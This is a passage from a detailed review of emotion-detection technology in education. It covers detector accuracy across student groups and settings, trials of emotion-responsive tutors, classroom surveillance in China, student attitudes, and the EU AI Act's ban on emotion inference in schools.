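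Averaging also leaves systematic errors in place. For example, a detector might learn to associate wrong answers with boredom. It might then report boredom in 30% of readings for students who struggle with mathematics and 10% for students who do well, scattered at random through the lesson. Its yearly averages would predict state test scores well, because struggling students would have higher averages. But for any particular student, the moments it flagged would be no more likely to be boring than the rest, so it could not tell a teacher when that student was bored.

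Researchers can check whether the emotion averages still improve the prediction once the model includes students' earlier grades and their share of correct answers. If they don't, the detector may only be measuring attainment indirectly. The model in the state-test study included performance along with emotion, so its high correlation cannot be credited to emotion alone.

Researchers can also measure whether the detector gives higher boredom scores to the moments when a student reports boredom than to the same student's other moments. The imaginary detector would get an AUC of 0.5 on this test, however well it predicted the exam. A pooled AUC, which mixes moments from many students, can be above 0.5 just because the detector distinguishes students who are often bored from those who rarely are, even if the test uses students who weren't in its training data.

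Evidence that emotion estimates predict long-term outcomes supports using their yearly averages for research, or for comparing lessons and textbooks across thousands of students. An alert that a particular child is confused now needs evidence that the estimates are accurate at particular moments.

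## How accuracy changes between groups of learners and settings

Researchers test a detector on specific students in specific rooms, and its score may not hold elsewhere. Another school may differ in how often each emotional state occurs, how students show it, how they use the software and where the camera is.

How often students are concentrating differs between schools, sometimes by enough to make a useful detector almost useless. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, used ASSISTments data in which observers recorded engaged concentration in 94% of observations at suburban schools and 56% at an urban one. If a hypothetical detector flagged 60% of the moments when students were not concentrating and 30% of the rest, about 61% of its alerts would be right at the urban school, but only about 11% at the suburban schools.

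Students in a new setting may also show less on their faces than the people in the training pictures, which for most face-reading models come from the web. Anindho, Venkatesha and Blanchard (2026), in *Evaluating Web-trained Facial Expression Recognition in Collaborative Problem-Solving*, ran such models on about 500,000 video frames of 27 students solving a problem in groups. The models' most common label was "neutral", whichever learning-related emotion was present.

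Differences in work habits cause similar problems for log-based detectors. A detector trained on fluent readers to treat long pauses as boredom will report too much boredom in a class where many students are reading in their second language.

### Log-based detectors in other schools

In 2014, Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues trained log-based affect detectors for ASSISTments on urban, suburban or rural students and tested them on the other groups. Detectors trained on urban or suburban students worked better on the other of those two groups than on rural students. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as a failure to work across the three groups.

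Karumbaiah and colleagues used data from one urban and three suburban schools. They left out three rural schools because of problems with the data, so they did not test the group that had done worst in 2014. The table shows the AUC of their engaged-concentration detectors.

| Training data | Tested on suburban students | Tested on urban students |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Urban | 0.58 | 0.66 |
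| Both | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Mixed training data slightly improved accuracy for suburban students but not for urban students, possibly because urban students supplied less than a third of the observations.

Which school the data came from could matter more than whether the school was urban or suburban. In another experiment, the researchers began training a detector for one suburban school with 68 old observations from elsewhere, then added new observations from the school itself. When the old data came from a second suburban school, detectors trained with two of the three methods soon caught up with one that had used the school's own data from the start. Old data from a third suburban school lowered the AUC by about 0.30, and the detector was still worse than random guessing after dozens of new observations. The second and third schools had only 103 and 68 observations, so chance may explain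 part of the difference.

In a much larger study, however, detectors trained on one group of users worked about as well on the others. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) grouped 69,174 users of an online mathematics platform by demographics and by how they used it, and found that training a separate detector for each group improved results only slightly. The actions the detectors relied on may have helped, since *Time to Scale*, which studied the same number of students, deliberately used actions common to many platforms. But the detectors matched the emotion labels only weakly, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

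Nasiar and colleagues looked for gaps between smaller groups. They used BROMP observations to build detectors for MATHia, a mathematics program. They also asked pupils to answer "Who am I?" 20 times, and compared the detectors' accuracy across the groups that pupils named. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. Its AUC was 0.55 for pupils who gave a particular West African nationality and 0.66 for those who gave another race or nationality. The boredom detector had an AUC of 0.56 for pupils who described themselves as good students, or good at mathematics, and 0.74 for those who mentioned being students without rating themselves.

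These gaps are weak evidence. The group of boys had at most 13 members and probably fewer than ten moments of confusion between them. With so few cases, an AUC of about 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, as large as the difference the researchers counted as bias. They also made 56 AUC comparisons, so some large gaps would appear by chance. Nasiar and colleagues treat the differences as reasons to study these groups in larger samples.

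### Cameras, lighting and skin tone

*Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings* (Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately two standard face models, HSEmotion and EmoNet, estimate valence and arousal in three learning environments. Camera angle, lighting, resolution and skin tone all had statistically significant effects on accuracy.

*Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?* (Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Vanderbilt University, measured the size of such effects. It used video of 69 students aged 11 to 18 and added iMotions, a commercial product, to the models tested. The study compared the models' readings for pairs of pictures that differed in one factor, and reported the shift as *Cohen's d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 or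 more is a large effect.

| What differed | Cohen's d, average of three models | Pairs of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.07 | 1,680 |
| Camera angle | 1.04 | 1,800 |
| Skin tone | 0.92 | 2,400 |
| Resolution | 0.76 | 1,550 |

A student who moves from a window seat to a dark corner could seem to change mood. These shifts were worse in an activity where students walked around in front of four cameras than in a laptop game.

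The researchers measured how far each reading moved, regardless of direction, so their figures would include random variation as well as consistent error. The effect of skin tone is also harder to isolate than that of lighting, because the same student cannot be filmed with a different skin tone.

The average error in valence, measured against the reference values, rose steadily across six skin types from lightest to darkest. It increased from 0.179 to 0.230 for EmoNet and from 0.240 to 0.312 for iMotions, on scales that normally run from −1 to 1, so both models' errors were about 30% larger for the darkest skin than for the lightest. The mismatch between the models' confidence and their accuracy roughly doubled, so a cut-off that hides uncertain readings would work less well for darker-skinned students.

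Emotion recognition software may miss some students' faces, leaving it unable to estimate their emotions. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found that every face detector it tested was less precise on people with darker skin. The gap was widest among the youngest people and fell to zero in dim light, possibly because the detectors did equally badly on everyone.

One likely cause is the training data. HSEmotion and EmoNet both learned expressions from AffectNet, a large set of labelled faces from the web. *TrustSkin* (2025) counted 52 dark-skinned faces among the 2,864 in its AffectNet test set. A model could misclassify all 52 and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

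### Models trained on adults and used on children

AffectNet's faces are also mostly adult. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five models trained on AffectNet, including EmoNet, on pictures and videos of children. The models correctly identified 66% to 96% of the expressions in posed studio portraits. On CAFE, a set of 1,192 more varied pictures of children aged two to eight, they correctly identified 49% to 64%.

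This drop does not prove that the children's age was the problem. The same models scored between 44% and 68% on AffectNet's own test pictures, and two of the five scored higher on CAFE. Untrained adults name only about 66% of the CAFE expressions correctly. All five models mistakenly treated an open mouth as a sign of surprise, which is better evidence that age was the problem.

The models were right about 69% of closed-mouth faces and 46% of open-mouth ones. Part of that difference comes from the mix of emotions in each group, but 10 to 21 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Depending on the model, 22% to 51% of open-mouthed children were labelled as surprised, compared with 6% to 14% of the others. The further a child's jaw dropped, the more models labelled the child as surprised. Pupils talk, yawn and read aloud in lessons, so a classroom camera would often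 record open mouths.

Video of spontaneous reactions was even harder for the models. On one set of clips, their accuracy was between 30% and 42%, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34%. Hallmen and colleagues attribute this partly to the children's talking and movement, and suggest using models that follow a face over time.

The valence and arousal scores that the Vanderbilt group studied may be especially fragile. EmoNet's agreement with human ratings of valence, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 on AffectNet, 0.22 on videos of children and 0.21 on a separate set of videos of adults. A school that buys such a model can therefore expect problems from any change of setting, even if its students are adults.

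### Culture, autism and disability

If people in different cultures express feelings differently, a detector trained in one country may misread students in another. The evidence on expressions gives good reason to expect this, but few researchers have tested it by running the same classroom detector in several countries. Existing comparisons are small, and most were made within one country.

In the CAFE pictures, the five models correctly identified the emotion in 53% of South Asian children's faces, 60% of Black children's and 61% of White children's. There were only ten South Asian children, and Hallmen and colleagues call the result exploratory. They suspect that the training data contain too few South Asian faces.

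The near-equal scores for Black and White children seem to conflict with the Vanderbilt results, but Hallmen and colleagues used labelled portraits and race categories, while Sadashiva and colleagues used classroom video and skin types. Dark skin may cause more difficulty in a badly lit room than in a portrait, which would be consistent with both results, though neither study tested this.

No published figures appear to show how much accuracy a classroom affect detector loses with autistic and disabled learners. *Facial Emotion Recognition based Engagement Detection* describes a neural network for judging autistic children's engagement, trained on faces of both autistic and typically developing children. The network was more accurate than an older technique, but that doesn't show whether it works as well for autistic children as for others.

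Emotion recognition is likely to make errors with disabled pupils. One test of vision-language models defined distraction partly as looking away from the screen, so an autistic pupil who listens better without looking at the speaker would count as distracted. A pressure-sensitive chair could mistake the movements of a pupil with a motor disorder for restlessness. Log-based detectors could also misjudge a blind pupil using a screen reader, who may take longer over every page. A school would have to test for such errors itself, but may have only one or two pupils with a given disability.

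### Bias in the labels

Human labellers can make the same mistakes as the software, and an ordinary fairness test will then miss those mistakes. Suppose labellers judge 1,000 moments in each of two groups of students, and the students are confused in 100 of the moments in each group. The labellers label every moment in group A correctly. In group B, students frown when they concentrate and keep a still face when lost, so the labellers miss half the confusion and wrongly label 50 other moments as confused.

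| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that judges label confused | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, truly confused | 100 | 50 |
| Detector's alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts that match the judges' labels | 80 | 80 |
| Alerts for truly confused students | 80 | About 41 |

The detector's alerts are actually correct about half as often for group B as for group A. An audit would still find it fair, because its precision, recall and F1 against the labels are all 0.80 for both groups.

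Biased labels can also make an accurate emotion detector look biased. If all the labels for group A were correct but half of those for group B were wrong, a perfect detector would match every label for group A and only half for group B. It would then appear biased against group B, and retraining it on the same labels would make it less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that emotion labels depend on who is in the picture. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of bias in expression datasets, cites earlier work that found gender and age to be the strongest influences on labelling. BROMP's certification test would not detect such an influence if it affected the trainee and the trainer in the same way.

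Software can also pass on bias when researchers treat its output as the standard. Ashwin and Biswas (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis*, ran HSEmotion and iMotions on videos of 53 students. The programs disagreed on about 17% of the labels, too many to check by hand, so the researchers used iMotions as a benchmark for HSEmotion's errors. They report more misclassification for students with darker skin but give no figures by skin tone. In the same research group's 2026 study, iMotions had the largest errors of the three models and the widest gap between skin types.

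Students' own reports are one check that doesn't depend on how observers read faces. If a detector matches observers equally well in two groups but matches self-reports much better in one, the observers may be misreading students in the other group. This mismatch is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the observers are wrong, because errors in self-reports may also differ between groups.

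### Retraining, calibration and audits

Retraining is the proposed remedy with the best evidence. Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each of their five networks, which turns the network's measurements of a face into an emotion category, using a mixture of adult and child faces. Accuracy on CAFE pictures of children who were not in the training data rose by 21 to 27 percentage points, while accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. In one model, the share of open-mouthed children wrongly labelled as surprised fell from 38% to 7%. The original networks' measurements of children's faces were evidently good enough, and the errors came from how the last layer sorted those measurements into emotions.

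Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children, or up to about 190 pictures. But the gain held only for similar pictures. When the researchers trained on three collections of children's faces and tested on a fourth, two models gained about five points on average, one gained nothing and two got worse. A school would therefore need labelled pictures of its own pupils, and the new labels could introduce new bias. The CAFE labels describe the children's expressions, not what they felt.

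Other results depend on how the researchers measured success. Sadashiva and colleagues retrained part of their models and added altered copies of the training pictures, which halved the average gap in error between the lightest and darkest skin, from 0.06 to 0.03. Ashwin and Biswas raised their model's average precision from 68.3% to 78.1%, but adding altered copies alone raised it to 77.0%. A technique designed to remove information about sensitive attributes lowered precision to 64.6% when used by itself. They don't report precision by skin tone, so it is unclear whether their model became fairer.

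Personal calibration corrects for how a student's face looks at rest, so it cannot help with a student who smiles when frustrated. None of these studies measured how much calibration narrows the accuracy gaps between groups.

The quality of a fairness audit depends on the groups it compares. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) used skin tone as an imperfect stand-in for race, which it describes as impossible to determine reliably from pictures. *TrustSkin* notes that lighting, cameras and annotators' biases affect skin-tone labels as well. Nasiar and colleagues avoided both problems by asking pupils to describe themselves, but most did not mention their gender or race, so the groups were small and the results very uncertain.

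## What happens when tutors and schools act on the labels

The harm from a wrong label depends on how it is used. A tutoring program that mistakes a thoughtful student for a bored one may offer an unneeded pep talk. If a university uses a similarly wrong label in a lecturer's appraisal, the lecturer may never find out about the mistake.

### How a tutor responds to an emotion

AutoTutor, the conversational tutoring program, chooses its next move with if-then rules about what the learner seems to know. Its developers later built Affective AutoTutor, which adds rules about what the learner seems to feel. *I Feel Your Pain*, a 2014 review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to emotion, describes roughly this loop.

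1. Software analyses the conversation and the learner's face and body movements.
2. A detector decides whether the learner is bored, confused or frustrated.
3. The rules select a response that takes account of both the feeling and the learner's knowledge.
4. The animated tutor speaks the response, with a facial expression and tone of voice to match.
5. The learner carries on, and the software takes a new reading.

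The tutor might tell a mildly bored learner that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and that it will help them get through it. It tells a confused learner that some of the material is confusing and that they will get it if they keep going. In both cases the tutor blames the material, so that learners are less likely to decide they are bad at the subject.

D'Mello and colleagues doubt that emotions affect learning directly. An anxious student, for example, learns less because worries about failing take up working memory, the limited mental space for holding and using information. A tutor can therefore try to change the task, the student's attention to it, or how the student thinks about it. AutoTutor's messages are mostly meant to change how the student thinks about the task.

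### Who learned more from Affective AutoTutor

The AutoTutor researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to the affective tutor or the original one for two 30-minute sessions. Learners who started with little knowledge of the subject learned more from the affective tutor than from the original, but only in the second session. Those who started with more knowledge learned less from the affective tutor in the first session. Gains rose from the first session to the second with the affective tutor and levelled off with the original. Learners who had used the affective tutor also did better on transfer tests, which measure how well people apply what they have learned to new problems.

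This is encouraging for beginners, but 84 learners is a small sample to split by both tutor and prior knowledge. An even split would leave 21 in each group, and a benefit that appears for one group in one session could be chance.

The trial also can't show which part of the tutor helped. The original tutor had neither the detector nor the emotional messages, so a tutor that gave the same messages at random moments might have done as well. That is a serious possibility because AutoTutor's detectors were weak at ordinary moments (average kappa 0.29), so many messages probably reached learners who felt something other than the detected emotion.

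### Other trials

Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman tested UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that holds spoken conversations and detects uncertainty from the sound of students' voices, their words and the course of the dialogue. They assigned 72 learners to one of three versions. The first added follow-up questions or a fuller explanation when a student gave a correct answer but seemed unsure of it. The second never responded to uncertainty, and the third added the same extra teaching at random points.

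Students who used the responsive version learned slightly more than the other two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detection errors reduced how often the tutor responded, and students who received more responses tended to learn more. Forbes-Riley and Litman concluded that the approach had merit. The correlation between responses and learning is weak support for this, because the students who received the most responses were those who most often gave correct answers that sounded unsure, and they might have learned more anyway.

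*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) compared a version of the system that adapted to both disengagement and uncertainty, a version that adapted only to disengagement, and one that ignored both. The two adaptive versions significantly increased users' success at the task, but only among men.

GazeTutor, a biology tutor, used a commercial eye tracker to detect when a learner looked away. It then told the learner to pay attention and repeated what they had apparently missed. Forty-eight learners studied four topics, some with this feature and some without. They did better on deep-reasoning questions with the feature, but they reported no more motivation or engagement. The messages became less effective over time. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained the most, while those with low aptitude did somewhat worse with the feature than without it.

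Winslow Burleson and Rosalind Picard built an animated companion for children working on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. It sensed each child's face, posture, skin conductance and pressure on the mouse. Four seconds later, it copied the child's expression and posture, swayed more if the child pressed the mouse harder, and reddened if the child was physiologically aroused. It could also tell children that the mind is like a muscle that grows stronger with effort. In a trial with 61 children aged 11 to 13, neither the copying nor the encouragement made a significant difference to perseverance, frustration or motivation. A later analysis suggested that girls who received both were less frustrated than girls who received only one, but each group had only seven or eight children.

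D'Mello and colleagues note that the effect of these tutors almost always depended on the type of learner, and conclude that tutors should adapt more closely to individuals. But the groups that benefited were beginners in one trial, high-aptitude students in another, girls in a third and men in a fourth. Researchers who look for subgroup differences in small samples will find some by chance, and those differences would look much like these.

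Some ways of changing how students feel worked without an emotion detector. Amber Strain and Sidney D'Mello asked learners to read the US Constitution as if a leading law firm were considering them for a copy-editing job. These learners reported more positive feelings and less confusion and frustration than learners given no special instructions, and they scored significantly higher on a test. They also scored higher than learners who searched the text for errors without imagining the job. The trial had 93 participants, and a second trial with 138 also found benefits.

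In another experiment, learners heard recorded heartbeats they believed were their own. They felt more positive and learned more than learners who heard nothing, and it made no difference whether the heartbeats were fast or normal. A tutor that seems aware of a student's feelings might therefore help even if its readings are wrong, and only a trial with random or false readings can rule this out.

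A tutor can also detect boredom correctly and respond badly. A message about why mathematics matters won't help a student who is bored because the work is too hard. In an earlier study that D'Mello and colleagues cite, telling students with little confidence in mathematics that the subject was relevant to their lives made them value it less, because they found the message threatening.

All of these trials date from 2014 or earlier, when tutors chose from a small stock of prepared responses. A tutor built on a modern language model can write a different response for each student. Trials would still need to compare its effect on learning with that of equally supportive messages that don't depend on the detector.

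### A 15% rise in participation

In *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025) connected an emotion detector to Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses, at a university technology faculty in Ecuador. Students' own phones, tablets and laptops analysed their faces, voices and writing. Students received motivational or supportive messages, and teachers saw reports of the class's emotions. They report that this helped teachers adjust workloads during midterm exams.

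The system uses *federated learning* to protect privacy. Each device adjusts its own copy of the model using the student's data and sends only the adjustments to a central server, so the pictures and recordings can stay on the student's device. The server averages the adjustments from all the devices and sends back an improved model.

Gutiérrez and colleagues compared university records for one semester before the system with records for one semester after it.

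| Measure | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participation | 67.5% | 77.6% | 10.1 | 15% |
| Average grade | 71.2% | 79.7% | 8.5 | 12% |
| Standard deviation of grades | 7.4 | 6.1 | −1.3 | |

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Students might have done better in the second semester because the courses were easier, the marking was more generous or they had become used to hybrid teaching. Gutiérrez and colleagues call the two semesters equivalent but don't explain whether the same students took comparable courses in both. It is also unclear how many students the averages include. The study had 150 participants, but only 58 were in the group that the paper describes as its field validation.

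The size of the improvement is another reason for doubt. The average grade rose by more than one standard deviation. If grades followed a bell curve, the average student in the second semester would have scored higher than about 87% of students in the first. That would be a remarkably large effect for occasional messages and workload changes, and a difference in courses or marking seems a more likely explanation.

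The paper also reports that students whom the system labelled as motivated had an average grade of 85%, compared with 65% for those it labelled as frustrated. But the system checked its predictions against students' later participation and grades, and administrators could adjust it when they didn't match. Any such adjustments may explain some of the difference. The system also read students' assignments and exam answers, and weak answers may sound more frustrated than strong ones.

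Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they did not test for statistical significance and had not established that the system caused the improvement. They still conclude that it had a measurable impact on student outcomes. A stronger design would have randomly assigned some classes to receive the messages while the others used Moodle as usual during the same semester.

### Counting raised heads in Nanjing

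Schools can also use cameras to monitor classes without trying to help individual students. Nanjing University installed such a system in 113 classrooms as part of a 31.5 million yuan ($4.72 million) upgrade. It had to roll back the pilot in November 2026 after an outcry, according to Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026).

The outcry followed leaked screenshots of the system. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reproduces one that shows a large lecture hall from three angles, with figures underneath. The system counted 95 of the 159 expected students, an attendance rate of 59.75%, and marked 70 students as late. It reported a "heads-up" rate of 92.63%, which matches 88 raised heads among the 95 students present.

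The university could present this figure as a measure of attention without inferring any emotion. The software only had to find each head and decide whether it was up or down, which is much easier than recognising boredom, and it may have done so accurately. But posture is weak evidence of attention. Ye Kefei, a blogger whose criticism China Digital Times translated, pointed out that one student may look down to concentrate on a textbook while another looks up and daydreams. Many students in the screenshot also had computers on their desks, so a raised head might have been facing a laptop.

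The figure can mislead even as a summary of posture. If the 70 late students were all among the 95 present, about three-quarters of the audience had arrived late. Only 55% of the students the system expected were in the room with their heads up. A viewer who saw only the 92.63% would think the class was going very well. Two decimal places are also too precise for a class this size, because one student lowering their head would have changed the rate by more than a percentage point.

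Nanjing University said the pilot was testing ways to track attendance and provide objective data for improving courses and teaching. It denied collecting biometric data for unauthorised facial recognition and denied linking attendance records to grades, although some teachers had reportedly suggested that attendance could affect grades or permission to sit exams. The system could also reportedly track whether lecturers were standing, sitting or walking, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussions.

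### How lecturers changed their teaching

According to Sixth Tone, students at Jiangnan University and Southern Medical University said academic staff had told them that teachers' evaluations would take into account heads-up rates, classroom interaction and how full the front rows were.

Han Yanyan, a lecturer at a university in southern China, learned that her classroom was monitored when she walked in on the first day of the autumn semester and saw the cameras. She usually began a new course with a joke, and had planned to chat with students about short dramas and using AI for homework. Instead, she chose her words carefully and kept close to the textbook because she feared the system might flag a spontaneous remark as off-topic. She didn't know what it recorded or whether the results would count in her annual review.

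She also began telling her students, "Heads up, look at me," which she felt disrupted her teaching. An instruction like this raises the heads-up rate whether or not students pay more attention. If universities judge lecturers by the rate, they can expect it to rise and become a less reliable measure of attention. Her anxiety eased after several months, when she saw that none of her colleagues had been disciplined because of the data.

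Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui province, learned only afterwards that her university had installed a system over the winter break to track students' attendance and teachers' punctuality. At first, any staff member who logged in could see every instructor's records. After strong objections, the university limited access to teachers and senior administrators.

These two lecturers' accounts don't show how common such reactions are, but they do suggest a harm that accuracy figures don't measure. A system meant to measure teaching made one lecturer's classes more cautious and less interactive, even though no one had punished her.

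### What students think of being sensed

To find out how students feel about such systems, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 university students in Australia six videos of imaginary learning software. In each video, the software either showed a hint on the screen or alerted a teacher to come and help. The first two videos didn't mention sensing. In the other four, the students learned that the software tracked gaze to judge attention or read faces to detect emotion. After each video, they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

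| Statement | No mention of sensing | Sensing in use |
|---|---|---|
| The system could make learning easier | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| It could help me get better grades | 3.50 | 2.66 |
| I would control the pace of my learning | 3.04 | 2.22 |
| Being observed would distract me | 2.97 | 3.90 |
| I feel anxious about using it | 3.03 | 4.22 |
| Being observed is uncomfortable | 3.26 | 4.33 |

The researchers had expected students to mind gaze tracking less than emotion detection, but the ratings showed no significant difference. Students disliked both.

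The students also preferred a hint on the screen to a visit from a teacher. With sensing in use, the average anxiety rating was 3.93 with hints and 4.50 with a teacher. Several students wanted to decide when to ask for help, and others worried that classmates would notice who was struggling. This is awkward for companies that sell dashboards to teachers, because a dashboard is meant to prompt the kind of visit these students liked least.

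Students then compared six ethical concerns in pairs and chose the more worrying one each time. They picked having no choice about using the technology in about 78% of the comparisons that included it, having no control over private information in 70%, and inaccurate detection of when students need help in about 38%. Better detectors would therefore not remove the main objections. Accuracy still mattered to many students, and 58 mentioned it in written comments. One said they could look upset or angry when concentrating hard. Another, who is autistic, expected their unusual facial expressions and limited eye contact to trigger unnecessary attention.

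Being watched may also change how students behave on camera. One student wrote, "I have to act and force myself to look more attentive," and said this was more distracting. If many students did the same, a detector would measure how well they could pretend to be attentive.

The ratings probably exaggerate the effect of sensing somewhat. The videos without sensing always came first, so students may have judged the later ones by comparison. They were also imagining the software instead of using it. In the Moodle study, 42 students and six instructors rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5. These students had all agreed to take part, could withdraw at any time and could have their data deleted, which may explain some of the difference. Students in monitored lecture halls often don't have these choices.

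### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers companies that sell such systems for this purpose as well as schools that use them. It has no exception for consent, so students' agreement would not make a banned system lawful.

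Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives two kinds of reason for the ban. The first is scientific. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The recital lists the resulting shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review of facial expressions used the same three criteria, among others. The second concerns power. Emotion recognition can lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights, and students and workers are poorly placed to refuse it.

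Lawyers disagree about whether weak science or the imbalance of power between institutions and students is the stronger reason to ban emotion recognition in education. Some critics argue that a ban based on the technology's weak science would lose its justification once the technology improved. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, replies that the imbalance of power is the main reason, and that even an accurate detector would let an institution monitor students in ways they could hardly challenge.

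The scope of the ban supports Kupiec. The ban applies in schools however accurate the system is. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The science behind tracking customers is no better, but customers can usually take their business elsewhere, whereas employees and students can't easily leave.

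### Smiles, text, attention and eye tracking

The ban depends on what the software infers and what data it uses. In its guidelines, the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from *biometric data*, which here means data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, heartbeat, eye movements or typing rhythm. The data don't have to identify the person. The guidelines include several examples relevant to schools, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that they are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment.

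| Use of AI | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Observing that a person is smiling | Not emotion recognition |
| Concluding that the person is happy | Emotion recognition |
| Inferring emotions from written text | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
| Inferring emotions from typing rhythm, faces or posture | Within the ban |
| Tracking eyes in an online exam to detect forbidden materials | Allowed under this article |
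| Using the same eye tracking to detect anxiety | Banned |
| Using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Banned |
| Detecting that students are talking to each other during an online lecture | Allowed under this article |
| Using emotion recognition in admission tests | Banned |
| Using it in role-play to train actors or teachers, with no effect on their marks | Allowed |

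Software may report an outward sign such as a smile, but a school may not use it to infer an emotion such as happiness. The Commission also warns against avoiding the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes.

On this reading, many of the systems described earlier would be illegal in an EU school. The Vietnamese classroom system reports only a score for the whole class, but it calculates that score by assigning an emotion to each face. The Commission suggests that software judging a crowd's mood from its noise level does not infer any individual's emotions, whereas software that looks for angry faces does. An emotion-reading app that a pupil chooses to use at home would be allowed, but not if the school required it.

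A language model that reads a student's typed messages would be outside the ban, even if it guesses at private feelings and is often wrong. Detectors that use only answers and hint requests also seem to be outside it, though the Commission doesn't discuss them. A detector that analyses how a student moves the mouse is probably covered, because the Commission counts characteristic movements as biometric. One program could therefore be banned while another that gives a teacher the same label, such as "frustrated", is not.

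Software that counts raised heads is harder to classify. A raised head is a visible gesture, and reporting gestures is not emotion recognition. But the Commission considers it banned to use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention. An EU university would probably face less legal risk displaying a heads-up rate than an "engagement score" calculated from the same video. Kupiec argues that courts should look at how an institution uses a system in practice, so renaming an engagement score might not exempt it from the ban.

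Tiredness creates a similar problem because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. A camera that reports sleepy students could therefore be legal while one that reports bored students is not, even if both rely on yawns and drooping eyelids. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* calls the line between emotions and such states thin. It also says it is unclear whether the ban covers software that identifies emotions but has another main purpose, such as monitoring exams.

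Another dispute is whether Article 5(1)(f), which mentions only emotions, also covers intentions, such as a plan to cheat or drop out. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret it as covering both, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the question unsettled. If the article covers intentions, exam software that infers from eye movements that a student means to cheat could be illegal, but software that only records where the student looked would not be.

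### Exceptions and the 2026 amendment

The European Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers treatment with certified medical devices. A school may use emotion recognition to help autistic students or to make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students. It may not use the technology to check students' general well-being or motivation, or even to detect depression or burnout.

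The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or cheating. One of the Commission's examples is an employer who measures stress or loss of concentration in people operating dangerous machines. This might also apply to a vocational school's workshop. Any use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, with no less intrusive alternative available. The school may not reuse the data for other purposes, such as grading.

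Schools that qualify for an exception must still follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate enough for the purpose it is used for. Kupiec doubts that emotion labels can meet this standard, since nobody can check them against what the student felt.

Regulators had begun to act against emotion recognition under the GDPR before the EU passed the AI Act. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop. Data protection law may therefore still limit systems that the AI Act's ban does not cover, including those that analyse text.

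Protection outside the EU can depend more on consent or public pressure. Ecuador's data protection law applied to the Moodle study, and Gutiérrez and colleagues obtained students' explicit consent to analyse their faces and voices. An EU university that offered the same system as a regular service would break the ban even if its students agreed, though it could keep the part that analyses forum posts. A public outcry ended the Nanjing pilot after the university had equipped the classrooms.

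The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the ban on emotion inference. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment withdrew nothing already in force and extended the list of banned practices from eight to ten. The additions took effect on 2 December 2026 and concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

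The amendment does affect schools that rely on an exception. The Act classes their emotion recognition systems as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the extra requirements for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the areas affected by the delay. Until December 2027, a school that uses emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons must stay within the limits of the exception and comply with the GDPR, but it does not yet have to meet these requirements.

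## Naming an emotion and understanding a learner

A law can stop a school from collecting emotion labels, but it doesn't settle how much a correct label would help a teacher. Suppose a student, Mina, frowns while doing a fractions exercise on a laptop, and "confused" appears beside her name on the teacher's screen. Her frown could have at least four explanations.

| What is going on | Is Mina confused? | What would help |
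|---|---|---|
| She can't see why two fractions need a common denominator | Yes | A hint or an easier example, unless she is close to working it out |
| The question asks her to share a cake but doesn't give the number of people | Yes | The missing number, and a corrected question for the next class |
| She quarrelled with a friend at break and keeps thinking about it | No | A quiet word, or a few minutes to settle down |
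| She is concentrating and the work is going well | No | Nothing |

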